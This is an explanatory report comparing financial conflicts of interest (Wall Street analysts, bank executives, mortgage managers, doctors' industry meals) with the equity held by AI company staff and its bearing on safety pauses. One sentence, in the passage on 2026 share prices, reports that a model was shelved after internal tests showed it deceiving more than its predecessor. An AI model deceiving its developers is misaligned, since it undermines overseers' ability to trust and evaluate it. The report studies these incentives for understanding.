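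Wilson suggested that researchers with a stake should still help design trials and interpret the data, but that people without one should run the trial and have the final say. Penn adopted a stricter policy in 2003. Unless there were compelling reasons for an exception, staff who ran a clinical trial could not own any shares in a private company that sponsored it, or more than $10,000 of shares in a listed one. A university can usually find another doctor to run the trial. If Anthropic applied the same limit to the people who test its models, hardly any of its staff would qualify, since Hill estimates that nearly all of them have equity worth far more.

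## Wall Street, 1998 to 2008: analysts and mortgage bankers

It is hard to tell how much James Wilson's shares influenced his gene therapy trial, partly because there is little record of what he privately thought at the time. The records from Wall Street are better. Regulators obtained e-mails that research analysts wrote while recommending shares to the public, and economists later traced the houses that mortgage bankers bought with their own money during the housing boom.

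A research analyst at a brokerage studies companies and advises clients whether to buy those companies' shares. In the late 1990s the biggest brokerages were also investment banks, which earned fees by helping the same companies sell shares and bonds. A company was unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst told investors to avoid its stock, so an analyst who gave honest advice could cost the bank money.

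### What Blodget and Grubman earned

Henry Blodget covered internet companies for Merrill Lynch. In November 2000 the firm asked its analysts to list what they had done for investment banking that year. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, Blodget replied that his group had worked on more than 52 completed or potential deals, and estimated that the deals it worked on had brought in about $115 million in a year. *Mopping up after Merrill Lynch* (Hellweg, 2002) reported that his pay rose from $3 million to $12 million, about a tenth of the $115 million, shortly after he sent such a list. Blodget was also the top-ranked internet analyst on Wall Street, so Merrill may have raised his pay partly to keep him.

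Jack Grubman covered telecommunications companies for Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. The SEC's *Complaint* against Grubman gives his pay and the investment banking fees Salomon earned from the companies he covered.

| Year | Fees from companies Grubman covered | Grubman's pay | Pay as a share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $359 million | $22 million | 6.1% |
| 2000 | $331 million | $20.2 million | 6.1% |
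| 2001 | $101 million | $6.5 million | 6.4% |

Grubman's pay stayed close to 6% of the fees every year, and both fell by more than two thirds in 2001. The SEC did not allege that Salomon used a formula, and the collapse of telecom shares would have reduced both figures anyway. But if the pattern held, a 10% fall in fees from the 2000 level would have cost him about $2 million a year. When he left in August 2002, he received a severance package worth about $19.5 million, which took his total since the start of 1999 to more than $67.5 million.

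Neither analyst's conflict of interest depended on owning shares in the companies he rated. Their position was closer to that of Purdue's sales representatives, whose bonuses rose with OxyContin sales, though the analysts earned at least a hundred times as much.

Salomon's retail brokers, whose clients had bought the shares Grubman recommended, ranked him last among the firm's analysts in 2000 and 2001, while the investment bankers ranked him first in 2000. In a January 2001 e-mail, Grubman wrote that he had answered a complaint about his scores from the head of research by asking whether Citigroup's chairman, Sanford Weill, liked the $400 million of banking revenue Grubman had brought in.

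### Private e-mails and public ratings

Merrill and Salomon both rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). Blodget gave no internet company a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. Grubman's group gave only one 4 and no 5s, because it preferred to stop covering a company rather than rate it that low. In its complaints, the SEC compared the two analysts' private messages with the advice their firms were publishing.

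| Company | Analyst | Private message | Published rating at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | Blodget | "Piece of junk" (October 2000) | Buy |
| Internet Capital Group | Blodget | Share price, then $12 to $15, "going to 5" (October 2000) | Accumulate, the second-highest rating |
| LifeMinders | Blodget | "I can't believe what a POS that thing is" (December 2000) | Accumulate, repeated 17 days later |
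| Focal Communications | Grubman | A "pig" that deserved a 4 (February 2001) | Buy, with a target of about twice the share price |
| Level 3 and five similar companies, including Focal | Grubman | "Must not remain buys" (April 2001) | Buy, for another two to six months |

In April 2001 Winstar, a telecom company Grubman covered, went bankrupt, and he told Salomon's bankers he had to lower his ratings on six others. The head of investment banking told him not to, because downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman left the ratings unchanged. Two months later he wrote to the head of US equity research that "most of our banking clients are going to zero", and that he had wanted to downgrade them but had met "huge pushback from banking".

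Merrill began covering GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, in January 2001, after winning some of its banking business. Blodget rated the stock neutral over the next year and a buy over the longer term. A junior analyst had objected beforehand that "the whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie". On the day the report came out, an investor asked Blodget what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, and he replied, "nothin".

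GoTo's shares were trading at around $10 on the day of the report, and they closed at $26.64 on 5 June. The next morning GoTo announced a share offering that left Merrill out, and Blodget lowered his rating. A colleague had drafted the downgrade on 25 May, the day Merrill's bankers learned that they would probably not get the work. So Blodget's published opinion was insincere and seems to have depended on fees, but the shares he privately dismissed more than doubled in five months.

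These accounts come from the SEC's allegations, and investigators naturally chose the worst messages. Merrill said in 2002 that the New York attorney general, who had published many of the same e-mails, had taken them out of context. Some messages are less damning, such as one from July 2000 in which an analyst who covered InfoSpace with Blodget wrote that he still believed in the company in the long term. Grubman's messages are much harder to read innocently, since he wrote that he wanted to lower the ratings and named the bankers as the reason he hadn't.

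Grubman also had a motive that would not show up in his pay. In November 1999 he raised his rating on AT&T from neutral to buy. Weill, who sat on AT&T's board, had asked him to take a "fresh look" at the company, and Grubman had asked Weill for help getting his children into a selective Manhattan preschool. Grubman later told someone privately that he had raised the rating to get them in. After the children were admitted, Weill arranged for Citigroup to pledge $1 million to the institution that ran the preschool, and Salomon earned $63 million from an AT&T share offering. When the story came out, Grubman said he had made up the explanation to impress a friend.

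### The 2003 settlement

Merrill settled first, agreeing in May 2002 to pay $100 million and to stop rewarding its 800 analysts for helping to win banking fees (Clendenning, 2002, *Merrill Lynch reaches settlement*). In April 2003 ten investment banks, including Merrill, reached a $1.4 billion settlement with regulators. Salomon's share was $400 million, including $75 million for independent research, according to NYU Law's database of SEC cases. The $400 million was about half of the banking fees Salomon had earned in three years from the companies Grubman covered.

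The SEC (2003) announced that Blodget would pay $4 million and could never work in the securities industry again. Grubman accepted the same ban and paid $15 million. Neither man admitted or denied the allegations. Blodget's payment was a third of one year's pay at his new rate, and Grubman's was 22% of what he had received since 1999, so both kept most of the money. The ban may have cost them more in lost pay than the fines did, although few firms would have paid a telecom analyst $20 million a year after the crash.

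### Did the industry reward optimism?

Blodget and Grubman were unusually well paid, and their e-mails can't show how other analysts behaved. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik studied the whole profession in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), using earnings forecasts made by about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They compared each analyst's forecasts with those of others who covered the same companies, then checked whose careers improved. They counted a move from a minor brokerage to a prestigious one, where pay was much higher, as an improvement.

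Analysts with more accurate forecasts were more likely to move up. But when Hong and Kubik compared analysts who were equally accurate, those who were more optimistic than their peers did better. If two analysts had both missed a company's profit by 10 cents a share, the one who guessed too high would have had better prospects than the one who guessed too low.

Two further results suggest that banking fees were part of the reason. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, to the careers of analysts who covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell. The same was true for analysts in general during the late-1990s stock boom.

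Hong and Kubik measured job moves, so they could not tell whether optimistic analysts believed their forecasts or were deliberately inflating them. The difference may not matter much to investors. If brokerages promote the people who are naturally most hopeful about companies, senior analysts will be too optimistic even if they all believe what they write.

### What Bear Stearns and Lehman executives took out

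Five years after the settlement, losses on American mortgages destroyed two of the firms that had signed it. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in March 2008 for a small fraction of its former value, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September.

James Cayne, chief executive of Bear Stearns, held 5.6 million shares, worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and got $61 million for them. Richard Fuld, chief executive of Lehman, held 10.8 million shares, worth $931 million at their peak in February 2007, and they became worthless. Several commentators concluded that pay couldn't have encouraged the two firms to take too much risk, since the people in charge had so much to lose.

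In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) argued that this counted only half of the money. They added up what the top five executives at each firm had received since 2000, using the firms' pay disclosures and the executives' reports of their share sales. The table is in millions of January 2009 dollars and leaves out salaries.

| | James Cayne | Bear Stearns' top five | Richard Fuld | Lehman's top five |
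|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Share sales, 2000–2008 | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Total, including stock left after the collapse | 388 | 1,462 | 523 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Net gain | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

Both executive teams made large gains overall, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. The executives sold shares every year, and neither firm asked for any of the bonuses back. Between 2000 and 2007, the Lehman executives with full figures available sold 23.5 million shares, more than the 18.8 million they still held in 2008.

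The argument in *The Wages of Failure* is about incentives and does not depend on anyone having foreseen the crash. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive an extra $10 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but each year has a 5% chance of destroying the bank and wiping out the $100 million of shares the executive still holds. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the strategy pays on average, even though a collapse would be a personal disaster. If the executive had to wait many years to take out the extra money, a collapse in the meantime would wipe that out too, and the strategy would be much less attractive.

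The net gains include eight years of performance pay, though people this senior would have earned a lot at any bank. Cayne's $28 million is small beside the $963 million he could have had by selling everything at the peak, which is good evidence that he did not know what was coming. Bebchuk and colleagues accept this. They conclude only that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, and concede that an executive who saw no danger would have made the same decisions without that incentive.

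### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) studied bank chief executives across the industry rather than at two failed firms. It found that they did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and found no evidence that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. As a result, the average chief executive lost at least $30 million and the median more than $5 million.

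They also found that banks did no better in the crisis when the chief executive's interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and there was some evidence that these banks did worse. Economists often recommend this kind of alignment, and it is one reason companies pay people in stock. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger share in cash bonuses, did no worse than the others.

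The two papers reach different conclusions about pay, but both conclude that bank executives didn't see the crash coming. *The Wages of Failure* adds up what executives received over nine years, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz look mainly at what they held when the crisis began and then lost. Both findings could be true of the same executive, who could have cashed out a fortune by 2006 and still lost another in the crisis.

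Bhagat and Bolton (2011) compared what the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions had taken out in earlier years with what they lost in 2008, and their results mostly supported Bebchuk and colleagues. Fourteen firms is a small sample, and even a clear link between pay and risk would not show which caused the other, since a bank that wants to take risks may choose to pay its executives in a way that rewards risk-taking.

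The finding about alignment with shareholders is the most relevant to AI companies. A large shareholding gives an executive a strong reason to care about the company's value, but shareholders can't lose more than they put in. When a big bank fails, the rest of the loss falls on lenders, taxpayers and people who lose their jobs. Shareholders may therefore accept risks that are bad for everyone else, and a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may accept them too. An Anthropic founder with $30 billion of stock would lose most of it if a Claude model caused a disaster, which is a reason to be careful, but the founder wouldn't bear the harm to people outside the company.

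### What mortgage bankers did with their own houses

After the crash, many people suspected that Wall Street's mortgage specialists had known the truth. These specialists worked in securitisation, which means bundling thousands of home loans together and selling investors the right to the repayments. Lawsuits had uncovered e-mails in which some of them called their own products garbage. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used property records as evidence of what the typical specialist believed.

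They reasoned that someone's work may reflect what their employer pays them to do, but buying a house puts their own money at risk. A person who expected house prices to collapse might still sell mortgage bonds for the bonus, but would be unlikely to buy a second home. House purchases are also better evidence of people's beliefs than trades in their employer's shares, which they may hold out of loyalty.

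The economists started with the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They drew 613 names to get 400 people they could trace, most of them vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors. They deliberately included more people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman, Countrywide and Washington Mutual. They then used deeds and tax records to find which houses each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

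One comparison group was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, so a difference between them and the mortgage managers is less likely to be due to one group having more money to spend. The other group was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the mortgage managers by age and place of work.

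**The tests.** For each year the economists divided the number of transactions of a given kind by the number of people who could have made one. If 300 people owned a home in January and 15 second-home purchases followed during the year, the rate was 5%. They then checked for four signs that the mortgage managers knew about the bubble:

- They sold homes, or moved to cheaper ones, between 2004 and 2006.
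- They at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones in those years.
- Their gains and losses on housing from 2000 to 2010 were better than those of the other groups.
- The homes they bought in the boom were cheaper relative to their incomes, as we would expect if they thought their bonuses wouldn't last.

The economists excluded first homes from the second test because people often buy them when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market.

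The mortgage managers failed all four tests. They did not sell early, and they bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses more often than the other groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 40%. The mortgage managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and the lawyers. Their purchases were also no more modest relative to their incomes, although the income data are rough. Between 2007 and 2009, many sold the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high pay to continue.

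People who worked for firms that created and sold the mortgage bonds did particularly badly, as did people at firms whose share prices fell furthest. Perhaps the firms that took the biggest risks had many employees who believed in them. But staff at failing firms were more likely to lose their jobs and have to sell a house at a bad time.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the average mortgage manager was not aware of a housing bubble or a coming crash, but some individuals may have known. The managers were not themselves subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records), so a manager could have thought subprime loans were terrible and still expected house prices in general to hold up. The economists also could not see the managers' other investments, though they note that betting against house prices was difficult and expensive for an individual.

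The home purchases also don't show why the managers were so confident. Cheng and colleagues note that badly designed pay can distort people's beliefs as well as their actions, and that their tests can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. The stock analysts also earned Wall Street bonuses, but not from mortgages, and they bought homes less aggressively. That would fit if earning money from mortgages made people more optimistic about housing, an effect similar to the self-serving judgment seen in laboratory experiments. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that work.

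Strong financial interests on Wall Street therefore went together with both sincere error and knowing deception. The difference matters for prevention. Investigators could catch Grubman by reading his e-mails, and the threat of a fine or a ban might have stopped him. The same methods would have achieved little with a mortgage manager who had just bought a beach house, because the manager was not hiding a different opinion.

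Staff at AI companies also reveal something about their beliefs when they keep shares they could sell. In April 2026, investors were ready to buy more Anthropic stock than its staff and other holders sold. Those who kept their shares probably believed in the company's future, but they could be mistaken, as the mortgage managers were about house prices.

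## The stakes side by side

Jack Grubman's $67.5 million came more than twenty years before Greg Brockman's $30 billion, so a fair comparison has to adjust for inflation. It also has to note that Grubman had already received his money as pay, while Brockman holds shares he has mostly not sold.

### Converting old sums into 2026 dollars

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of the things households typically buy. The conversion is:

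sum in 2026 dollars = sum then × (2026 index ÷ index in the earlier year)

The index averaged 82.4 in 1980 and is about 330 in 2026. Herbert Boyer's Genentech shares were worth $66 million on the day of the listing, or about $264 million in 2026 dollars ($66 million × 330 ÷ 82.4). The 330 is a rounded estimate because the year isn't over, but a figure of 335 would raise Boyer's total by only $4 million. For money that arrived over several years, the table uses a year near the middle or assumes equal yearly payments.

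| Holder | Year | Instrument | Sum then | In 2026 dollars | Salary multiple | People with such a stake | Could it be sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick Seitz, tobacco scientist | About 1986 | Consulting fees, probably over nine years | $585,000 | $1.8 million | 13 | | Already cash |
| Edward Horrigan, tobacco executive | 1989 | Payout on leaving | $46 million | $122 million | | | Already paid |
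| One branch of the Sackler family | 2008–2017 | Owners' withdrawals after tax | $2.9 billion | $4.2 billion | | Two branches of several people | Already withdrawn |
| Herbert Boyer, Genentech | 1980 | Shares | $66 million | $264 million | 1,300 | 2, with Robert Swanson | On the stock market |
| Jack Grubman, stock analyst | 1999–2002 | Pay and severance | $67.5 million | $129 million | | | Already paid |
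| James Cayne, Bear Stearns | 2007 | Shares at their peak | $963 million | $1.5 billion | | 2, with Richard Fuld | Yes |
| Top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, average | 2000–2008 | Bonuses and share sales | $248 million | $387 million | | 10 | Already cash |
| Anthropic employee, average | December 2026 | Options and RSUs | $66 million | $66 million | | 600 to 2,800 | In stages |
| Anthropic founder | December 2026 | Shares | $30 billion | $30 billion | 21,700 | 7 | 1.4% sold at the listing |
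| OpenAI employee, average | 2025 | One year's equity grant | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 7 | About 4,000 | Only in company-run sales |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | May 2026 | Shares | Nearly $30 billion | Nearly $30 billion | | 1 | Only in company-run sales |
| xAI staff | 2026 | SpaceX shares | | | | | In stages |
| Google DeepMind employee, average | 2019 | One year's staff costs, including stock | $640,000 | $830,000 | | About 1,000 | Vested stock, yes |
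| Matt Deitke, Meta | 2025 | Pay package over several years | $250 million | $256 million | | | As it vests |

Some of the salary multiples are rough. Those for Seitz and Boyer are based on typical professors' pay instead of their own, and OpenAI's is based on starting salaries. The multiple of 21,700 is Dario Amodei's.

Hill's count is 600 Anthropic employees above $100 million and 2,800 above $10 million. The range of 600 to 2,800 people uses both counts because the average holding at the listing price fell between $10 million and $100 million.

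The xAI row is nearly empty because neither xAI nor SpaceX has disclosed what its AI staff hold. The DeepMind figure is one year's cost, not a stake, and it includes expenses other than pay.

### Years of household income

Incomes have risen faster than prices, so adjusting for inflation understates how large a 1980 fortune was relative to other people's incomes. Dividing each fortune by the median US household income accounts for this. That income was $17,710 in 1980, according to the Census Bureau, so Boyer's stake equalled about 3,700 years of it. The Census figure for 2024 was $83,730, and the table below uses extrapolations of about $86,000 for 2025 and $88,000 for 2026.

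| | In 2026 dollars | Years of median household income at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cash each Anthropic founder raised in the listing | $280 million | 3,200 |
| Boyer's stake | $264 million | 3,700 |
| Deitke's package | $256 million | 2,900 |
| Grubman's pay and severance | $129 million | 1,600 |
| Horrigan's payout | $122 million | 1,600 |
| Average Anthropic employee's equity | $66 million | 750 |
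| Seitz's fees | $1.8 million | 23 |
| Average OpenAI grant for 2025 | $1.5 million | 17 |

In 2026 dollars, Boyer's stake was slightly smaller than the cash each Anthropic founder raised. Measured in years of household income, it was about a sixth larger, because household income has risen about fivefold since 1980 while prices have risen fourfold. Boyer's and Deitke's amounts are almost equal in dollars, but Boyer's is more than a quarter larger in years of household income.

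Measuring the largest fortunes in years of median income doesn't change their order, because the gaps between them are too wide. An Anthropic founder's $30 billion is about 340,000 years of median income. Each Sackler branch took out about 54,000 years' worth, and Cayne held about 19,000 years' worth at his peak.

### What a 10% fall costs an Anthropic employee

At the $126 price of 4 December, a 10% fall takes $12.60 off each share, so the options and RSUs of Anthropic's staff lose:

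(1.77 billion options + 1.03 billion RSUs) × $12.60 ≈ $35 billion

Divided among 5,300 employees, the loss is about $6.7 million each. Anthropic doesn't publish its average salary, but the loss would equal about 22 years of pay at $300,000 a year, or 40 years at $165,000, the middle of the range Anthropic advertised in 2024 for an administrative post.

The median employee has much less to lose. By Hill's estimates, that person's equity was worth about $15 million at $126. A 10% fall would cost them $1.5 million, or five years of pay at $300,000 a year.

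The median chief executive of a very large US company in 1994 gained or lost about $3.3 million, in 2026 dollars, for each 10% move in the company's share price. The average Anthropic employee therefore has about twice that exposure, and the median employee has a little less than half.

### What happened to share prices in 2026

These sums give people a reason to resist caution only if caution lowers the share price. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

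Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened on the day the company announced a delay for safety reasons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), and they closed 15.9% higher at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's staff gained an average of about $7.7 million each on paper that day, and each founder gained about $3.5 billion.

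The delay may have had little to do with the rise. The price had already recovered from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to nearly $92 at the previous close. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes the rise as part of a six-session rally. On the same Monday, the investment bank Baird began recommending the stock, with a target price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but investors may have taken them as a sign of how capable the next model would be.

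Economists normally isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the price change predicted by the stock's usual relationship with the wider market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate that relationship. The shares also move a lot without a pause announcement. On 4 December they rose 4.1% while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell by around 8%, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). We can infer from 30 November only that any worry about a six-week delay didn't outweigh whatever else was pushing the price up.

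In his earlier essay, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. In early trading on Monday, an index of semiconductor companies was down about 6%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Nvidia closed 3.4% lower, losing about $177 billion in market value, according to 郑's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026).

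Alphabet rose by about 2% that morning. One explanation, from D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria in Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, is that if progress slows, the companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and keep earning money from the ones they have. If so, a general slowdown could make a DeepMind researcher's stock more valuable. Reuters reported that Meta rose about 2%, while *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* in The Straits Times reported a fall of more than 1.4%, perhaps because the two recorded prices at different times.

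SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell 2.5%. If xAI and X make up a fifth of SpaceX and the rest of the company kept its value, the AI business lost 12.5%. But the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.7% in early trading. If SpaceX would have fallen that much anyway, the remaining 0.8-point drop implies a 4% loss for the AI business.

Even these figures are less informative about a slowdown than they appear. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, and traders put the chance of a US interest-rate rise that week at nearly 89%. Luria also pointed out that no company had announced a moratorium on training, so investors were reacting to a proposal they may have expected to fail.

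OpenAI has no public share price. The nearest substitute is SoftBank's, because SoftBank was expected to have about $65 billion invested in OpenAI by October. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13.2% on 14 September, but Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing the weekend before. In June, SoftBank had fallen 13% on reports of a possible listing delay alone, according to IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026). On 4 December, SoftBank swung from a 15% gain to a 10% loss after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, according to *SoftBank Aktie*.

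OpenAI also paused training of its frontier models for two weeks in August, and in September it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). There is no measured market reaction to either decision.

### Estimating the cost of a longer pause or a strict rule

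No government has yet imposed a strict limit on AI development, so nobody has observed how one would affect prices. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but it gives no figure for this risk.

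A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a pause makes all of a company's future profits arrive later but doesn't otherwise change them. The fall in the company's value is:

fall = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return investors demand and t is the length of the delay in years. If r is 15%, which is an assumption, a six-week delay lowers the value by about 1.6%, which would cost the average Anthropic employee about $1.1 million. A delay of about nine months would lower the share price by 10%.

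The calculation overstates the cost in one way, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models during a pause, but it understates the cost if rivals use the time to take Anthropic's customers. A law that binds every company would remove most of that risk, so a six-week pause should cost shareholders less if it is required by law than if Anthropic pauses voluntarily.

A permanent cap on how capable models may become would remove some future profits instead of postponing them. The loss would depend on how much of today's share price reflects expected profits from models that nobody has built. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so investors who value it at well over $1 trillion are presumably counting heavily on such models.

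### Are AI stakes larger per person?

The largest AI stakes are far bigger than those in the earlier cases. An Anthropic founder's holding is worth about seven times what a whole Sackler branch took out, around 20 times Cayne's peak holding and more than 100 times Boyer's. Even the fifth of Musk's SpaceX stake that depends on xAI and X was worth about $138 billion at the listing price.

The claim is weaker for ordinary staff. The average Anthropic employee's $66 million is about half what Grubman or Horrigan received, and the median employee's $15 million is about an eighth. But Grubman and Horrigan were among the best-paid people in their industries. In 2001, Purdue's sales representatives, who were ordinary staff, received bonuses averaging about $133,000 in 2026 dollars. The average OpenAI grant for 2025 was worth nearly 12 times that. There aren't enough figures to say what an ordinary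 researcher at DeepMind or Meta holds.

### Are they spread over more people?

Hill estimates that nearly everyone at Anthropic had more than $1 million of equity at the listing. By comparison, the Bear Stearns and Lehman figures cover ten people, and the Purdue fortune belonged to one family.

The difference is smaller across a whole industry. New York's attorney general found that nine large banks paid bonuses of more than $1 million to almost 5,000 people for 2008 alone, in the middle of the financial crisis. Those banks employed well over a million people, so fewer than one in 200 received such a bonus.

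Biotechnology is harder to compare, because Krimsky's team counted academics with company ties but not the money each had at stake.

### Did people acquire them faster?

The AI founders gained more dollars per year than anyone in the earlier cases. Anthropic's founders each gained about $30 billion in just under six years, an average of $5 billion a year. Brockman averaged a little over $4 billion a year from 2019. Each Sackler branch withdrew about $420 million a year in 2026 dollars, and Boyer gained about $59 million a year between founding Genentech and listing it.

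Boyer's $500 investment became $66 million in four and a half years, a gain of more than 130,000-fold. Anthropic's share price rose about 22-fold between March 2025 and December 2026, although most of those who benefited had paid nothing for their equity. Much of that rise came in bursts. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company's valuation had nearly doubled, from $183 billion to about $350 billion, in the two months to November 2025.

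Employees outside AI have also gained large sums quickly. Most of Anthropic's staff had worked there for less than two years when it listed, so a median employee with $10 million at the listing had probably gained more than $5 million a year. Grubman averaged about $35 million a year in 2026 dollars, all of it in pay he could keep when telecom shares collapsed.

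## Whether a larger stake distorts judgment more

Comparing the size of stakes helps in judging bias only if more money means more bias. The National Academies committee thought this a reasonable assumption, but the relationship can't be proportional. An Anthropic founder's stake is about 17,000 times what R.J. Reynolds paid Frederick Seitz, in 2026 dollars, and no one's judgment can be 17,000 times as distorted as another's. Money can at worst turn a correct judgment into a wrong one, so its effect must level off somewhere. If it levels off at a few thousand dollars, the difference between a $1.5 million grant at OpenAI and a $30 billion holding at Anthropic helps little in deciding whose view of the risks to trust.

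### Free meals and prescriptions

The best data on small sums come from American doctors. Drug companies must report what they give doctors, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, has data on what those doctors prescribe. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, studied 279,669 doctors who prescribed drugs from four classes in 2013. They examined whether doctors who had accepted a meal promoting the leading brand in a class prescribed that brand more often than its alternatives. The meals cost less than $20 on average.

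| Promoted drug | What it treats | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio for doctors who had one meal | Share implied by the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

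The odds ratio compares the odds that a prescription was for the promoted drug between doctors who had the meal and doctors who did not. The last column applies this ratio to the average share, which gives a rough estimate because the average includes doctors who had meals.

Doctors who had several meals, or meals that cost more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs even more often. Larger amounts therefore went with more prescribing, but all the amounts were within the price range of a lunch.

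DeJong and colleagues described their result as "an association, not a cause-and-effect relationship". Sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like the drug. The timing also casts doubt on cause and effect, because the meals took place between August and December while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so doctors wrote many of them before the recorded meal. According to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals*, the researchers adjusted for each doctor's specialty, location and general preference for brand-name drugs. That doesn't rule out an existing preference for the particular drug.

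Carey, Lieber and Miller, in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, dealt with this problem by following the same doctors and drugs over time. Paid and unpaid doctors had similar prescribing trends before a payment, and the paid doctors then prescribed more of the company's drug in the months just after it. This is much better evidence that the payments caused the change. But Medical Xpress (2020) reports that sales of the promoted drugs rose by about 4% in the following year, well below some earlier estimates.

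In Washington, DC, even doctors who received less than $500 a year in gifts from drug companies prescribed drugs that cost $114 on average, compared with $85 for doctors who received none, according to *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*. The average was higher still for doctors whose gifts were worth more. Here too, companies may have given more to doctors who already prescribed expensive drugs.

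If a doctor earns $250,000, a $500 gift is 0.2% of a year's pay. The average OpenAI grant for 2025 was about seven years of starting salary, some 3,500 times as much relative to pay. If gifts as small as the doctor's can shift a professional decision, nearly everyone with AI equity has enough at stake for money to matter. But a doctor's free lunch usually comes with a sales pitch, which may account for some of the effect. Choosing between two similar pills also takes less thought than deciding whether to release an AI model.

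### Who pays for a drug trial

Company funding is also associated with favourable research results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64% of industry-funded ones to do so.

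The usual flaws in study design didn't explain the difference. The industry-funded studies were more likely to report that they had properly hidden which patients received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some researchers interpreted the data favourably. Companies may also have funded trials mainly of products they expected to succeed, which would produce more good results even if no one's judgment was affected.

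Lundh and colleagues compared industry-funded studies with studies that had no industry funding. They did not compare large grants with small ones, so their review supports the idea that sponsorship matters but doesn't show whether more money matters more.

### Bias from taking a side

Experiments avoid the problem of selection because researchers can assign people an interest at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Both sides read the same case materials, but each tended to think that a fair settlement was one that favoured itself, which made them less likely to agree. Babcock and Loewenstein traced the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence and reported that correcting for it could reduce failed negotiations. They also found a self-serving bias in real pay negotiations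 between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

The lawsuit experiments are good evidence that a financial stake can change what people sincerely believe. They varied which side people were on but not how much money they could win, so they don't show whether a larger stake changes beliefs more.

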